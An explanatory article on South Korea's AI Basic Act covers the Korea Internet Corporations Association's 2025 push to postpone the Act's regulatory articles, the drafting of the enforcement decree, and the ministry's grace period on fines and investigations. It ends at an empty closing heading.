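# The Korea Internet Corporations Association and the AI Basic Act: the 2025 dispute over the enforcement decree and the grace period on fines

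## What did the AI Basic Act leave undecided in 2025, and whom does the association represent?

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence, provides state support for the AI industry and imposes duties on companies that offer AI products and services. It has been in force since 22 January 2026. For most of the year before that date, the duties existed only in outline because the National Assembly had left much of the detail to an enforcement decree, a binding set of rules that the president issues. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) was still drafting the decree, along with guidelines on how to comply. During 2025, the Korea Internet Corporations Association (KINA), a trade body for internet companies, asked for the regulatory parts to start up to three years later and for clearer, narrower duties.

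### KINA and its members

KINA was founded in 2000, and some English-language reports call it K-Internet. Its members include the Korean companies Naver (search), Kakao (messaging) and Coupang (online retail), as well as Google Korea, Netflix and Meta, according to the Asia Business Daily article *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*. Its chairman, Park Sung-ho (also spelled Seong-ho or Sungho), publicly presented its position on the Act.

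The foreign members have real weight inside the association. When Google Korea rejoined the board in 2023, four of the eleven vice-chair companies that vote on board resolutions were foreign (Google Korea, Netflix, Meta Korea and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google Korea Returns as Vice Chairman Member of Korea Internet Corporations Association*. Google had first become a vice-chair in 2008 and stepped down in 2013, amid a dispute over the export of Korean map data and friction with local firms. A KINA position on AI is therefore a joint position of Korean platforms and some of their largest foreign competitors. This makes the association better suited to opposing rules that burden both groups than to arguing for the protection of Korean firms from foreign ones.

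Much of KINA's regular work is tracking regulation. Its research institute publishes a yearly white paper. The 2022 edition, *2022 인터넷산업규제 백서* (2023), combined industry statistics, a survey of users and businesses, and expert ratings of the year's regulatory bills. A later edition, which Park Sung-ho presented in April 2025, put the Korean internet industry's 2023 sales at 632 trillion won and its workforce at 2 million. It also counted 492 bills on internet regulation in the four-year Assembly term that began in 2020. Eight in ten of those bills lapsed. KINA took this as a sign that the bills had little substance, though bills can also lapse because committees don't have time to consider them.

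KINA's members had much at stake because of how the Act defines the companies it covers. Its duties fall on the "AI business operator", a term that covers two kinds of company, according to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026). The first kind develops and provides AI, and the firm's examples are Naver, with its HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT. The second builds products or services on AI that a developer supplies, as the Korean company Wrtn Technologies does with its writing service. Someone who only uses AI output to make their own content is a user and has no duties under these rules.

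A large platform can easily be both kinds of operator. NAVER describes itself as the country's largest internet company, with businesses in search, commerce, fintech, cloud, AI and robotics. Its revenue was 10.74 trillion won in 2024. A company like this trains a model and then uses it in its own search, shopping and payment services, so one duty can apply to many products. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* notes that the Act also covers overseas businesses that provide AI to users in South Korea, so the members based abroad cannot avoid it either.

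These companies had also dealt with their regulator before the act. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the legal scholar Sangchul Park (2026) traces the MSIT office in charge of AI back to the old telecommunications ministry, which had stretched its authority from network carriers to internet platforms by reading a category in telecom law broadly. He attributes MSIT's choice of a single law for all sectors partly to public pressure to legislate fast and partly to the ministry's wish for a larger remit. Park is an involved critic, since MSIT asked for his advice in 2021 and he advised against following the European Union's model.

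### Support and duties in one law

The Act has 43 articles in six chapters. Chapter 1 contains the general provisions, Chapter 2 covers national strategy and the bodies that set it, and Chapter 3 (Articles 13 to 26) covers support for industry, including research funding, training data, data centres and help for start-ups. Chapter 4 opens with voluntary ethics measures, then sets out the binding duties on operators in Articles 31 to 36. The last two chapters cover administration and penalties. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank that favours lighter regulation, describes the Act as the first anywhere to put strategy, industrial policy and regulation into a single statute.

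Politics explains much of this design. The Assembly merged 19 bills to produce the Act, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sangchul Park describes the result as logrolling, in which each camp accepts the other's provisions to get its own. According to Park, MSIT officials hinted informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion and accepted regulation to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. KINA's chairman welcomed the legal basis for fostering the industry and sought to delay only the regulation.

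### The articles in dispute

**Article 31** sets three transparency requirements, which Shin & Kim set out. Paragraph 1 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI (the notice duty). Paragraph 2 requires operators that provide generative AI to mark its output as AI-generated. Paragraph 3 requires that users be able to recognise clearly when an AI system made sound, images or video that are difficult to tell from reality. Paragraphs 2 and 3 together form the labelling duty, often called the watermark rule. Both apply to a realistic AI-generated video, and Sangchul Park considers this overlap a drafting error by a committee with too little technical expertise.

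The text also left unclear which businesses had to apply the mark when an AI-made image passes from a model's developer to an app that runs on the model and then to a platform that displays it. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported that this uncertainty was a major point of contention at a meeting in spring 2025.

**Articles 33 to 35** govern high-impact AI, which the Act defines in Article 2. In the English translation, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system must meet two conditions. It must have the potential to "significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights", and its use must fall in a listed field. The Act names ten:

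- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils

An eleventh item lets the government add fields by decree. Most of KINA's members do not run power stations or waterworks, so they were exposed mainly through hiring and credit tools and any fields the government might add later. The statute gives no measure for "significantly".

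Article 33 requires an operator to review in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and the operator may ask MSIT to confirm the answer. If the AI is high-impact, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, measures to protect users, human oversight, records of all this, and an explanation, as far as is feasible, of how the system reaches its results and what data trained it. Article 35 adds an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. ITIF's summary of the statute calls this an "effort-based requirement", which is weaker than the obligations in Article 34 because operators only have to try to carry out the assessment.

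Article 40 lets MSIT investigate companies. Officials may demand materials, enter a company's premises and inspect its books when they find or suspect a breach, or when they receive a report or complaint. MSIT may then order the company to correct the problem. The Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported that MSIT added the clause on 21 November 2024, the day the responsible subcommittee approved the bill, and that lawmakers accepted it with little discussion. MSIT told them it needed the power for problems such as deepfake crimes, but Article 40 covers suspected breaches of the Act in general. One parliamentary aide objected that the state could now investigate companies whenever it liked. That is an overstatement, because officials need a suspected breach or a complaint, although anyone with a grievance can file a complaint.

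Article 43 sets administrative, not criminal, fines of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars). According to ITIF, a company can be fined for failing to give users the advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative if it is a foreign company that must have one, or disobeying a corrective order from MSIT. Shin & Kim explain that a company that omits the required label faces a corrective order and can be fined only if it ignores that order. The duties on high-impact AI are enforced the same way.

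The fines are small for KINA's larger members. The maximum fine equals about three millionths of Naver's 2024 revenue. Redesigning services, keeping the required records and opening its offices to inspectors would burden such a company more.

### Who could change what

The rules are set out in three kinds of text, of which the Act ranks highest. Sangchul Park notes that the South Korean constitution gives legislative power to the National Assembly, though both its members and the executive may propose bills. MSIT could therefore have proposed a postponement but not enacted one. The start date is in the Act's addenda and has the same protection as any other provision, so KINA's main request needed a vote of the Assembly. By April 2025, a bill for a three-year delay was before the Assembly.

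The enforcement decree also binds companies, but only on matters the Act delegates to it. MSIT writes the draft and must publish it for comment before the government can issue the decree. This takes months but needs no vote in the Assembly. Ministerial notices rank below the decree and cover particular technical points. Guidelines rank below the notices, and in them MSIT explains how it interprets the rules and gives examples. MSIT can rewrite a guideline at any time, but guidelines have weak legal force because a court can interpret the Act differently.

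| Subject | Fixed in the Act, so a matter for the Assembly | Open to MSIT through the decree, guidelines or enforcement practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 22 January 2026 | How strictly to enforce after that date |
| Notice and labelling (Art. 31) | The duties themselves | The form of notices and labels; exceptions |
| High-impact AI (Arts. 2, 33) | The ten named fields; the operator's own review | Criteria for judging impact; extra fields; the confirmation procedure |
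| Operators' duties and impact assessment (Arts. 34, 35) | The types of measure | The contents of each document; when compliance with another law is enough |
| Investigations (Art. 40) | The power to demand documents and inspect | Cases in which MSIT will hold back |
| Fines (Art. 43) | The three breaches and the ceiling | When MSIT begins to impose them |

ITIF's September 2025 recommendations follow nearly the same division. ITIF asked the Assembly to remove the disclosure mandates in Article 31 and rewrite Articles 33 to 35, and it asked MSIT to use the decree to limit data requests and set a grace period before fines.

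In practice, the boundary left MSIT considerable discretion. Sangchul Park mainly objects that the ministry used subordinate rules to change the Act's logic by treating many companies that deploy other firms' AI as users who need protection, when the Act was meant to regulate them. The presidential council on AI strategy later directed MSIT to pursue amendments to the Act itself, which suggests that the ministry could change little more through rulemaking.

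The Assembly was able to amend the law at short notice. On 30 December 2025, just over three weeks before the start date, it passed an amendment to strengthen support for the industry, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The amendment did not change the start date. MSIT then had to write a further decree to fill in the new provisions, and it put the draft out for comment in May 2026.

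### From passage to entry into force

The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, to take effect a year later. The Ministry of Science and ICT's release on the Act's passage, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), calls that year a "grace period". This is separate from the grace period on fines that the ministry announced later.

MSIT had planned to publish drafts of the decree by the end of June 2025, which would have given companies about seven months with the text. It missed that target, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a review for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. On 8 August the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, was still promising publication "soon", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jemyung Ryu, Vice Minister of Science and ICT*. A first draft of the decree went to the National AI Strategy Committee,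 the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, on 8 September. Drafts of the notices and guidelines followed on 17 September.

The next steps were also delayed. In September, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) planned to open the formal comment period in October and finish the decree within the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December. MSIT invited comments on the guidelines until 21 January 2026, according to the press release that opened the period, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government issued the final decree on 21 January. The duties took effect the next day, when MSIT also published the final guidelines.

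## What did the association ask for, and do its arguments hold?

KINA objected to the AI Basic Act within a week of its passage. Over the next four months it asked for an amendment, then a phased start, and finally a three-year postponement. Its complaints hardly changed, and several were stronger reasons to clarify the rules than to delay them.

### From amendment to postponement

On 31 December 2024, five days after the Assembly's vote, KINA's Digital Economy Research Institute published an issue paper called "Promotion Laws That Block Industry: The Paradox of the AI Basic Act". According to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the institute's first complaint was that the act was too vague. It argued that without specific standards for a "significant" impact, a company in the early stages of development can't easily judge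 whether the rules on high-impact AI will apply to its product. The institute also found no concrete standards for data quality, fairness or ethics.

The paper also described risk assessment, certification and prior impact assessment as an excessive administrative and financial burden that would slow development and delay launches. This argument grouped together duties of very different weight. The heavier ones concern high-impact AI. A chatbot that drafts advertising copy is generative but not high-impact, so its provider generally only has to give notice and label the output.

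The institute had a stronger case on investigations. It objected that Article 40 lets a simple complaint trigger an investigation, which it considered a much lower bar than other laws set. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that the clause had already met objections on 17 December, when the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee passed the bill. At the committee, MSIT said that follow-up legislation could deal with disagreements about the bill's scope.

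Finally, the paper argued that the law could hurt South Korea's competitiveness. The country had chosen a restrictive framework similar to the European Union's AI Act, while the United States and Japan left more to companies, and the institute feared that this would widen the technology gap between countries. The paper recommended "a prompt review and amendment" of the provisions it considered harmful. Asia Business Daily mentions no request to delay the law.

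The request for more time came on 25 February 2025, when KINA's chairman, Park Sung-ho, testified at a public hearing of the Assembly committee responsible for science and ICT. He proposed that the provisions supporting industry go ahead and that the regulatory parts follow in phases, after a grace period of about two to three years. South Korea would be the first country to implement such a law in full, he argued, and enforcing the regulation first could burden the whole industry. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* also records what he wanted on the disputed articles:

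- **Labelling:** Park said the Act made it hard to grant broad exemptions from the notice and labelling duties, and he hoped the decree would provide them.
- **Investigations:** MSIT had promised to use its power as little as possible. Park asked it to take care that investigations did not infringe operators' rights. Critics of the clause feared that a company could file a false complaint against a competitor.
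- **High-impact AI:** Park doubted that subordinate rules would help much. The concept was hard to define, and if companies had to wait for the decree or for official interpretations, they would struggle to respond to a fast-changing market.

The last two requests on that list differ in kind from the first. Park thought the decree could fix the problems with labelling but not those with high-impact AI. If a decree cannot fix a problem, the remaining options are to amend the Act or delay it.

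When he presented KINA's white paper on internet regulation to the press on 23 April, Park said the regulation should start three years late, the upper end of his earlier range. He noted that lawmakers had recently proposed a bill to that effect. He used labelling as his example, asking the audience to imagine a short AI-generated voice clip that had to carry a 10-second disclaimer, or a beautiful AI-generated video with a large notice across it. He argued that deepfakes did not justify labelling all AI-generated content.

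The Act required neither the 10-second disclaimer nor the large notice. It left the form of the label to the decree, and MSIT had not yet published a draft. The example was therefore a warning about a badly written decree, which careful drafting could prevent without a postponement. Park seems to have recognized this. According to The Asia Business Daily, he said that KINA would ask for exceptions or a defined scope, that watching Europe was another option, and that he wanted to review the draft decree before judging it. He said a postponement would be good, but he was "not sure if postponement alone is the best solution".

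KINA has no other known public statements on the Act, and no known statement or written submission on the drafts of September to December 2025. It may have commented privately or through its member companies. Other trade bodies filed comments, including CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, but their positions are not evidence of KINA's.

### The postponement bill

Park did not name the bill he meant. Judging by its terms and timing, it was probably the one that Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party, then the largest party in the Assembly, announced with a group of colleagues on 17 April 2025, six days before Park's press conference. That bill would have delayed Articles 31 to 35 for three years, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). Hwang said that premature regulation could make the country miss its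 chance to become an AI power.

Those five articles contain the disputed duties and the safety requirements for the most advanced models, but not the investigation power in Article 40 or the fines in Article 43. Both would therefore have taken effect on time. Officials would have had little to investigate, because most of the duties a company could breach would not yet have applied. But the bill did not change the low threshold for opening an investigation, so KINA would have faced the same problem in January 2029.

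The bill had better prospects than most because Hwang's party won the presidency that June, but it still stalled. *AI law revision may not proceed quickly* (Yoo, 2025) reported that Hwang said shortly after the inauguration that the Assembly was unlikely to review it soon because the new government had not yet announced the details of its AI policy. Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to Basic Act on Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* lists a bill from the same date, No. 2209896, as under deliberation. This is probably Hwang's bill, though the entry does not show the sponsor.

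The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, merging nine bills into one. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describes provisions on a national AI research institute, public-sector use of AI and access for people with disabilities, but no delay. It is unclear whether Hwang's bill to postpone the regulatory articles was among the nine, but it became moot once those articles took effect.

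Lawmakers have since moved on to the content of the duties. They introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The article describes proposals on labelling, security, training data and workers' rights, but none that would suspend the regulation.

### Going first

The case for delay rests on three claims: that South Korea would be the first country to enforce a full AI law, that the terms were too vague to comply with, and that early rules would make Korean companies lose ground. Park's version of the first claim was only partly true when he made it. The EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and its bans on certain uses of AI began the month he testified. Its rules for high-risk AI were due on 2 August 2026, a little over six months after the nearest Korean equivalent, the duties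 on high-impact AI. Park asked for a delay of two to three years, but less than one year would have been enough to let Europe go first.

The EU then delayed some provisions of its own AI law and weakened others after businesses and policymakers argued that the law made European companies less competitive, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*. 이 and 남 (2026) set out the new timetable in August 2026 in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*. It compares with the Korean timetable as follows.

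| Subject | South Korea | EU | Korean lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users about AI and labelling its output | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2026; existing systems have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks | About 6 months |
| AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring | 22 January 2026 | 2 December 2027 | About 22 months |
| AI built into medical devices | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2028 | About 30 months |

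The premise is therefore much truer for high-impact AI now than when Park put it forward. The Financial News editorial *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (January 2026) said that South Korea would be the first country to put a comprehensive AI regulatory law into full operation. That is a fair description of the duties, but not of the penalties. The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, while the Ministry of Science and ICT promised to hold back its fines for at least a year.

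Going first is a disadvantage because there are no foreign rules to learn from. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who heads the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, told 이 and 남 that the government might draw on the EU's specific standards when it revises the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI. With a later start, it could have done so before the duties applied. But a three-year delay would have moved the Korean start to January 2029, later than every date in the table. It would also have tied Korean policy to a timetable that Europe had already changed once under pressure from its own companies, and neither government will learn much if each waits for the other to test the rules.

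Park's position on leadership was also mixed. At the April press conference, he said South Korea had followed advanced countries until now and that it was time to guide them. He may have meant leading through lighter regulation, but a country that wants others to follow its approach has to accept some of the risk of trying it first.

### Vague terms

Others besides KINA found the Act vague. Choi told the February hearing that the problem was uncertain concepts such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". Evidence since then mostly supports both KINA and Choi. MSIT's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, of which 212 (46 percent) were about the transparency duties, according to the Electronic Times report *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). In November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, was still criticising the Act for leaving it unclear who bore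 which duties, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026).

These arguments do not show that compliance was impossible. A company that asks how to word a notice has usually accepted that it must give one. The Act states the duty to tell users about generative AI fairly plainly, but leaves the threshold for a "significant" impact unclear. An operator unsure about that threshold can ask MSIT for confirmation, though Park thought this kind of procedure too slow.

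A survey from the weeks before the Act's start date is better evidence that MSIT finished the decree late than that the Act was impossible to follow. Only 2 percent of 101 AI companies, or about two, had prepared for compliance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World’s First AI Framework Act*. The figure came up on 6 January 2026 at a roundtable that Hwang Jung-a hosted with Startup Alliance, a start-up support group. The government did not issue the final decree until 21 January, so no company could have prepared for the final text before the roundtable.

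The right remedy depends on whether the problem was the late decree or the wording of the Act. If it was the late decree, the Assembly could have started the duties a fixed time after the decree appeared, perhaps the seven months that MSIT had originally planned to give companies. That would have been a much shorter postponement than KINA wanted, and it would have put pressure on the ministry to finish. If the problem was the Act's wording, a delay alone would not fix it. The Korean law firm Hwawoo made a similar point about the EU's postponement, which moved the deadline without changing the requirements.

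Some of the vagueness is in the Act itself. In July 2026 the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo introduced a bill to split the labelling duty, so that developers would add machine-readable marks and companies building services on their models would add marks that people can see. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that a study group on reform of the Act began turning its ideas into draft articles in September. These efforts are closer to what KINA's issue paper first proposed than to the postponement KINA later sought. An Assembly official told 안 that the new bills reflected needs that had emerged while the law was operating. Officials would have learned less about those needs if no company had had to comply for three years.

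### Lost ground

The claim that early rules would set Korean companies back is the hardest of the three to test. KINA could point to a March 2024 survey, which MSIT cited at the February hearing, that put South Korea 1.3 years behind the United States in AI technology. Japan was 1.5 years behind, Europe 1.0 and China 0.9. South Korea's lag is a reason to worry about anything that slows its companies down.

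The survey doesn't measure the effect of regulation, however, because it predates both the Korean Act and the EU's. Japan, which KINA's paper presented as a less restrictive competitor, was further behind than South Korea, so the figures don't fit the simple view that lighter regulation produces a stronger industry. Neither the issue paper nor Park's testimony, as reported, gave a figure for compliance costs or for how far companies would fall behind.

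ITIF shared KINA's fear. Its 2025 column for the Korean publication TechM, *Korea's Basic AI Act Risks Stalling the Engine It Seeks to Build*, warned that being first carried its own risks. But the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, dismissed the regime as toothless after MSIT released its draft decree in September 2025. The size of the penalties supports Min's view. A breach of the EU's labelling rules can bring a fine of 3 percent of sales. For a company with Naver's 2024 revenue, that would be about 320 billion won, more than 10,000 times the Korean maximum.

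The burden also depends on where the companies compete. Inside South Korea, Naver and Google have the same duties towards Korean users. MSIT may find it easier to inspect an office in Seoul than one in California, which would tilt enforcement against local companies, but KINA is badly placed to make that complaint because it has foreign members. In Europe, Korean companies must meet European rules whatever the Assembly decides. An executive at a Korean AI company told 이 and 남 that those rules would add to exporters' costs but might also make Korean AI more trusted and more competitive. The burden KINA described is most plausible for companies still developing products at home that they plan to sell in countries with lighter rules.

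Park's most concrete example of lost competitiveness at the hearing concerned the Fair Trade Commission's effort to regulate online platforms. He feared that Naver might be unable to offer an AI model that used its blogs and maps to answer questions, because the commission could treat this as Naver favouring its own services. Postponing the AI Basic Act would not have removed that risk, which came from separate rules.

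### The people the rules protect

A delay also has a downside for people outside the AI business. Until January 2029, a company could have used high-impact AI to screen job applicants or assess loans without meeting any of the Act's duties on such systems. Lee (2025), in *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations*, notes that unethical uses of AI grew rapidly in South Korea along with the technology, and that the Assembly meant the Act to provide safeguards. In its reported statements, KINA discusses the costs of regulation to companies in some detail but does not say who should bear the harm if a system goes wrong during the delay.

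Civic groups thought the planned protections were too weak even without a delay. The *Korea CSO Joint Statement* urged the government to accept the National Human Rights Commission's recommendations on the draft decree, arguing that the decree needed substantial revision to protect human rights. Kang similarly argued in November 2026 that the procedures for establishing responsibility and compensating the victim are still inadequate when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. The civic groups saw the weak protections as a reason to strengthen the rules, though one could also argue that a postponement would have withheld little from the public.

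The argument from harm is weaker for labelling than for high-impact AI. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate is only a user, with no duty to label it, and can also use a tool whose provider ignores Korean law. Labels may help viewers recognise a fake, but they don't stop anyone from making or sharing it. Park therefore had reason to question whether deepfakes justified marking everything, but his objection supports exempting harmless content more than it supports three years without any labels.

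The EU's postponement treated these cases differently, giving companies more time on high-risk AI but letting the transparency duties start in August 2026, with a short extension for machine-readable marks in existing systems. It also kept 2 December 2026 as the start of a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Hwang's bill would have delayed all the duties in Articles 31 to 35 for three years, including both those for labelling a holiday video and those for a system that decides who gets a loan.

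## What does the grace period on fines suspend, and how far does it meet the call for delay?

MSIT relaxed enforcement of the duties but did not delay them. They took effect on 22 January 2026, and the ministry promised that for at least a year it would generally neither investigate companies nor fine them. The policy broadened over the nine months it took to reach that form.

### From exceptions to a general pause

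The first concession, in April 2025, concerned investigations rather than fines. MSIT told start-ups and smaller companies at a consultation meeting that the decree might allow exceptions to its investigation power. The Asia Business Daily reported that this did not satisfy them. One participant objected that without clear criteria, officials could interpret the exceptions as they liked. Another said that a malicious complaint could destroy a start-up, which had no legal team and would have to take staff off other work to respond.

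MSIT addressed fines on 8 September, when it presented its first draft of the decree. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry planned a guidance period during which it would respond to breaches with corrective orders and advice before fining anyone. It had not decided how long the period would last. Nine days later it set a minimum of one year. Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the ministry could still investigate companies and order them to correct problems during that year. The ministry might also vary the period by industry and company size.

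The September plan also included some of the criteria that start-ups had asked for. MSIT could skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if someone had complained for private gain or to obstruct officials. It took these criteria from existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions. Only the one on improper complaints addresses the fear of malicious competitors. If MSIT skips an investigation because it already has enough evidence, the company still faces the penalty.

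The formal draft of 12 November kept both exceptions. In the accompanying press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT repeated that the grace period on fines would last at least one year and said it was still collecting opinions on the details.

The largest concession came in January 2026. The final grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). MSIT will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life, human rights violations or other serious social problems. A company that breaks the rules can now usually expect advice instead of the corrective order it could have expected under the September plan.

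The exception is less clear for fines. Shin & Kim describe it as an exception for investigations, while the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, applies it to fines as well. A company involved in a fatal accident might therefore face both an investigation and a fine. MSIT's examples also leave the threshold uncertain. A loan-screening system that rejected applicants because of their sex would violate a fundamental right, but it is unclear how many people it would have to harm before MSIT stepped in.

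### An announced policy

The grace period appears to be an announced policy, not a provision of the decree. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea unveils draft AI decree, plans to suspend fines*, reported that the draft decree itself suspended fines for at least a year. In its release that day, however, MSIT listed the draft's main provisions article by article and mentioned the grace period separately, as something it planned to operate. Shin & Kim likewise cite articles of the Act and the decree for each duty, but only press releases for the grace period.

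MSIT can therefore extend, narrow or end the policy without changing any legal text. A company that MSIT fined in 2026 could argue that it had relied on the policy, but no provision would exempt it. Hwang's bill would have given companies firmer protection, because only the Assembly could have brought the duties forward again. It is also unclear whether MSIT could fine a company in 2027 for a breach that ended in 2026.

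### How a fine arises

Without the grace period, a case would run as follows, according to Shin & Kim and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*:

1. MSIT investigates a suspected breach or a complaint.
2. If the company failed to give users advance notice, MSIT can fine it straight away. The same applies to a foreign company that failed to appoint a required domestic representative.
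3. For other breaches, including missing labels, MSIT first issues a corrective order, which can require the company to stop what it is doing and fix the problem.
4. If the company ignores the order, MSIT can fine it.

The law firm BKL gives the same three grounds for a fine. Cooley, an American law firm, adds refusing an inspection. This is probably a mistake, since the other three lists don't include it.

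Oddly, MSIT can fine a shop immediately for failing to disclose its chatbot, but it must first give a company whose tool produces unlabelled deepfakes a chance to correct the problem.

The September plan would have removed only the fines from this sequence. The final terms normally stop it before the investigation begins.

### A chatbot without a notice

정 and 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, give an online shop that builds its customer-service chatbot on another company's language model as a typical example of an operator under the Act. In March 2026, such a shop might run its chatbot under a human name without telling customers that they are talking to generative AI. The human name matters because the shop would not need to give notice if the use of AI were obvious, for example from the chatbot's name or the text on the screen.

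| | Has the shop broken the Act? | What can MSIT do in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year postponement | No, because the notice duty starts in January 2029 | Nothing under Article 31 |
| Grace period | Yes | Advise the shop; investigate or fine it only in an exceptional case |
| No relief | Yes | Investigate the shop and fine it up to 30 million won, without a corrective order first |

For a shop willing to break the law, a postponement and the grace period would have felt much the same in March 2026. But if the shop's chatbot still has no notice when MSIT ends the grace period, the ministry can fine the shop at once. A postponement would have given the shop until January 2029 to add one.

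A shop that means to obey the law gains much less, because it had to add the notice by 22 January 2026 whether or not MSIT was imposing fines. KINA's larger members, which have legal departments and reputations to protect, are probably in a similar position. The grace period protects them from fines if they misread an unclear rule, but it doesn't give them the extra time to redesign their products that KINA wanted. It is also guaranteed for only one year, while Park first proposed two to three.

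The pause on investigations matters more to these companies than the pause on fines, because a corrective order could force a company like Naver to change a service that millions of people use. The final terms therefore gave KINA's members considerably more than the September 2025 plan, even though the minimum length of the grace period stayed the same.

### What companies must still do

The government has deferred the sanctions but not the duties, as a lawyer at Hwawoo stressed in a column (정 (2026), *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*). A company must still review whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. The lawyer advised companies to record their reasons even when they conclude that it is not, because otherwise they cannot prove they did the review. The lawyer also advised companies that use another firm's AI to secure a contractual right to see the developer's assessment and supporting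 documents.

According to Shin & Kim, operators of high-impact AI must keep documents on their safety measures for five years, longer than the guaranteed year of the grace period. An inspector could therefore ask in 2030 for documents from 2026, and an operator that had not complied in 2026 would have none to provide.

A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it exceeds certain size thresholds, or if MSIT has fined it for ignoring a corrective order. The second ground will rarely apply while MSIT is holding back both corrective orders and fines.

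The grace period covers only the AI Basic Act, so other regulators can act as before. In 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won on Scatter Lab, a Korean start-up, for using people's KakaoTalk conversations without their consent to develop its chatbot Iruda (Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*). That is more than three times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. In February 2025 the commission announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of privacy law. Neither case was about a missing AI notice, and the commission would have a reason to act against the shop in the example only if the shop mishandled its customers' data.

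### Does deferral empty the law?

Kyoungsic Min described the Act as toothless partly because fines were deferred. Min quoted MSIT documents that described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", and argued that the deferral removed the threat of punishment and left privacy law as the only serious check on AI companies. The article calls the grace period "multi-year", which overstates what MSIT had promised. Min acknowledges that the ministry had not yet set a length, and the ministry has since committed only to at least one year.

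Min's objection has become stronger. The article was about fines, and MSIT later extended the pause to investigations and corrective orders. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Sangeun Lee, 2025) reported that in November 2025, before that extension, civil society groups were calling the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry voices said it would harm competitiveness.

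MSIT has replied that companies need help before punishment. An official said in September 2025 that the rules were a guide to help the industry adapt. The ministry promised expert advice and a budget to help companies pay for verification, certification and impact assessments. It also set up a help desk. The Electronic Times reported that by September 2026 the desk had received 117 online enquiries about whether a system was high-impact, the second most common subject after transparency.

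The approach also has support from abroad. 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon Web Services (AWS) considered the Korean law a reference case for other countries, with a first year devoted more to guidance than to punishment. AWS sells computing and AI services to companies that the Act covers, so it has an interest in lenient enforcement.

A year of guidance makes sense where the rules are unclear, because a company can make an honest mistake about whether its system has a "significant" impact, and a fine would teach it little. The case is much weaker for the notice duty. The shop in the example could add a line of text to its chatbot in an afternoon, so it does not need a year in which MSIT will rarely even order it to add one. The September plan would have handled this better, because companies would have had a year without fines while MSIT could still have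 stopped obvious breaches.

Guidance also works best when companies expect enforcement to follow, and a grace period with no end date weakens that expectation. A company that added its notices and labels on time has paid for work that a less careful competitor may still be putting off. There are no known figures on how many operators have complied since January 2026, so it is unclear how common such delay is.

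### The position in December 2026

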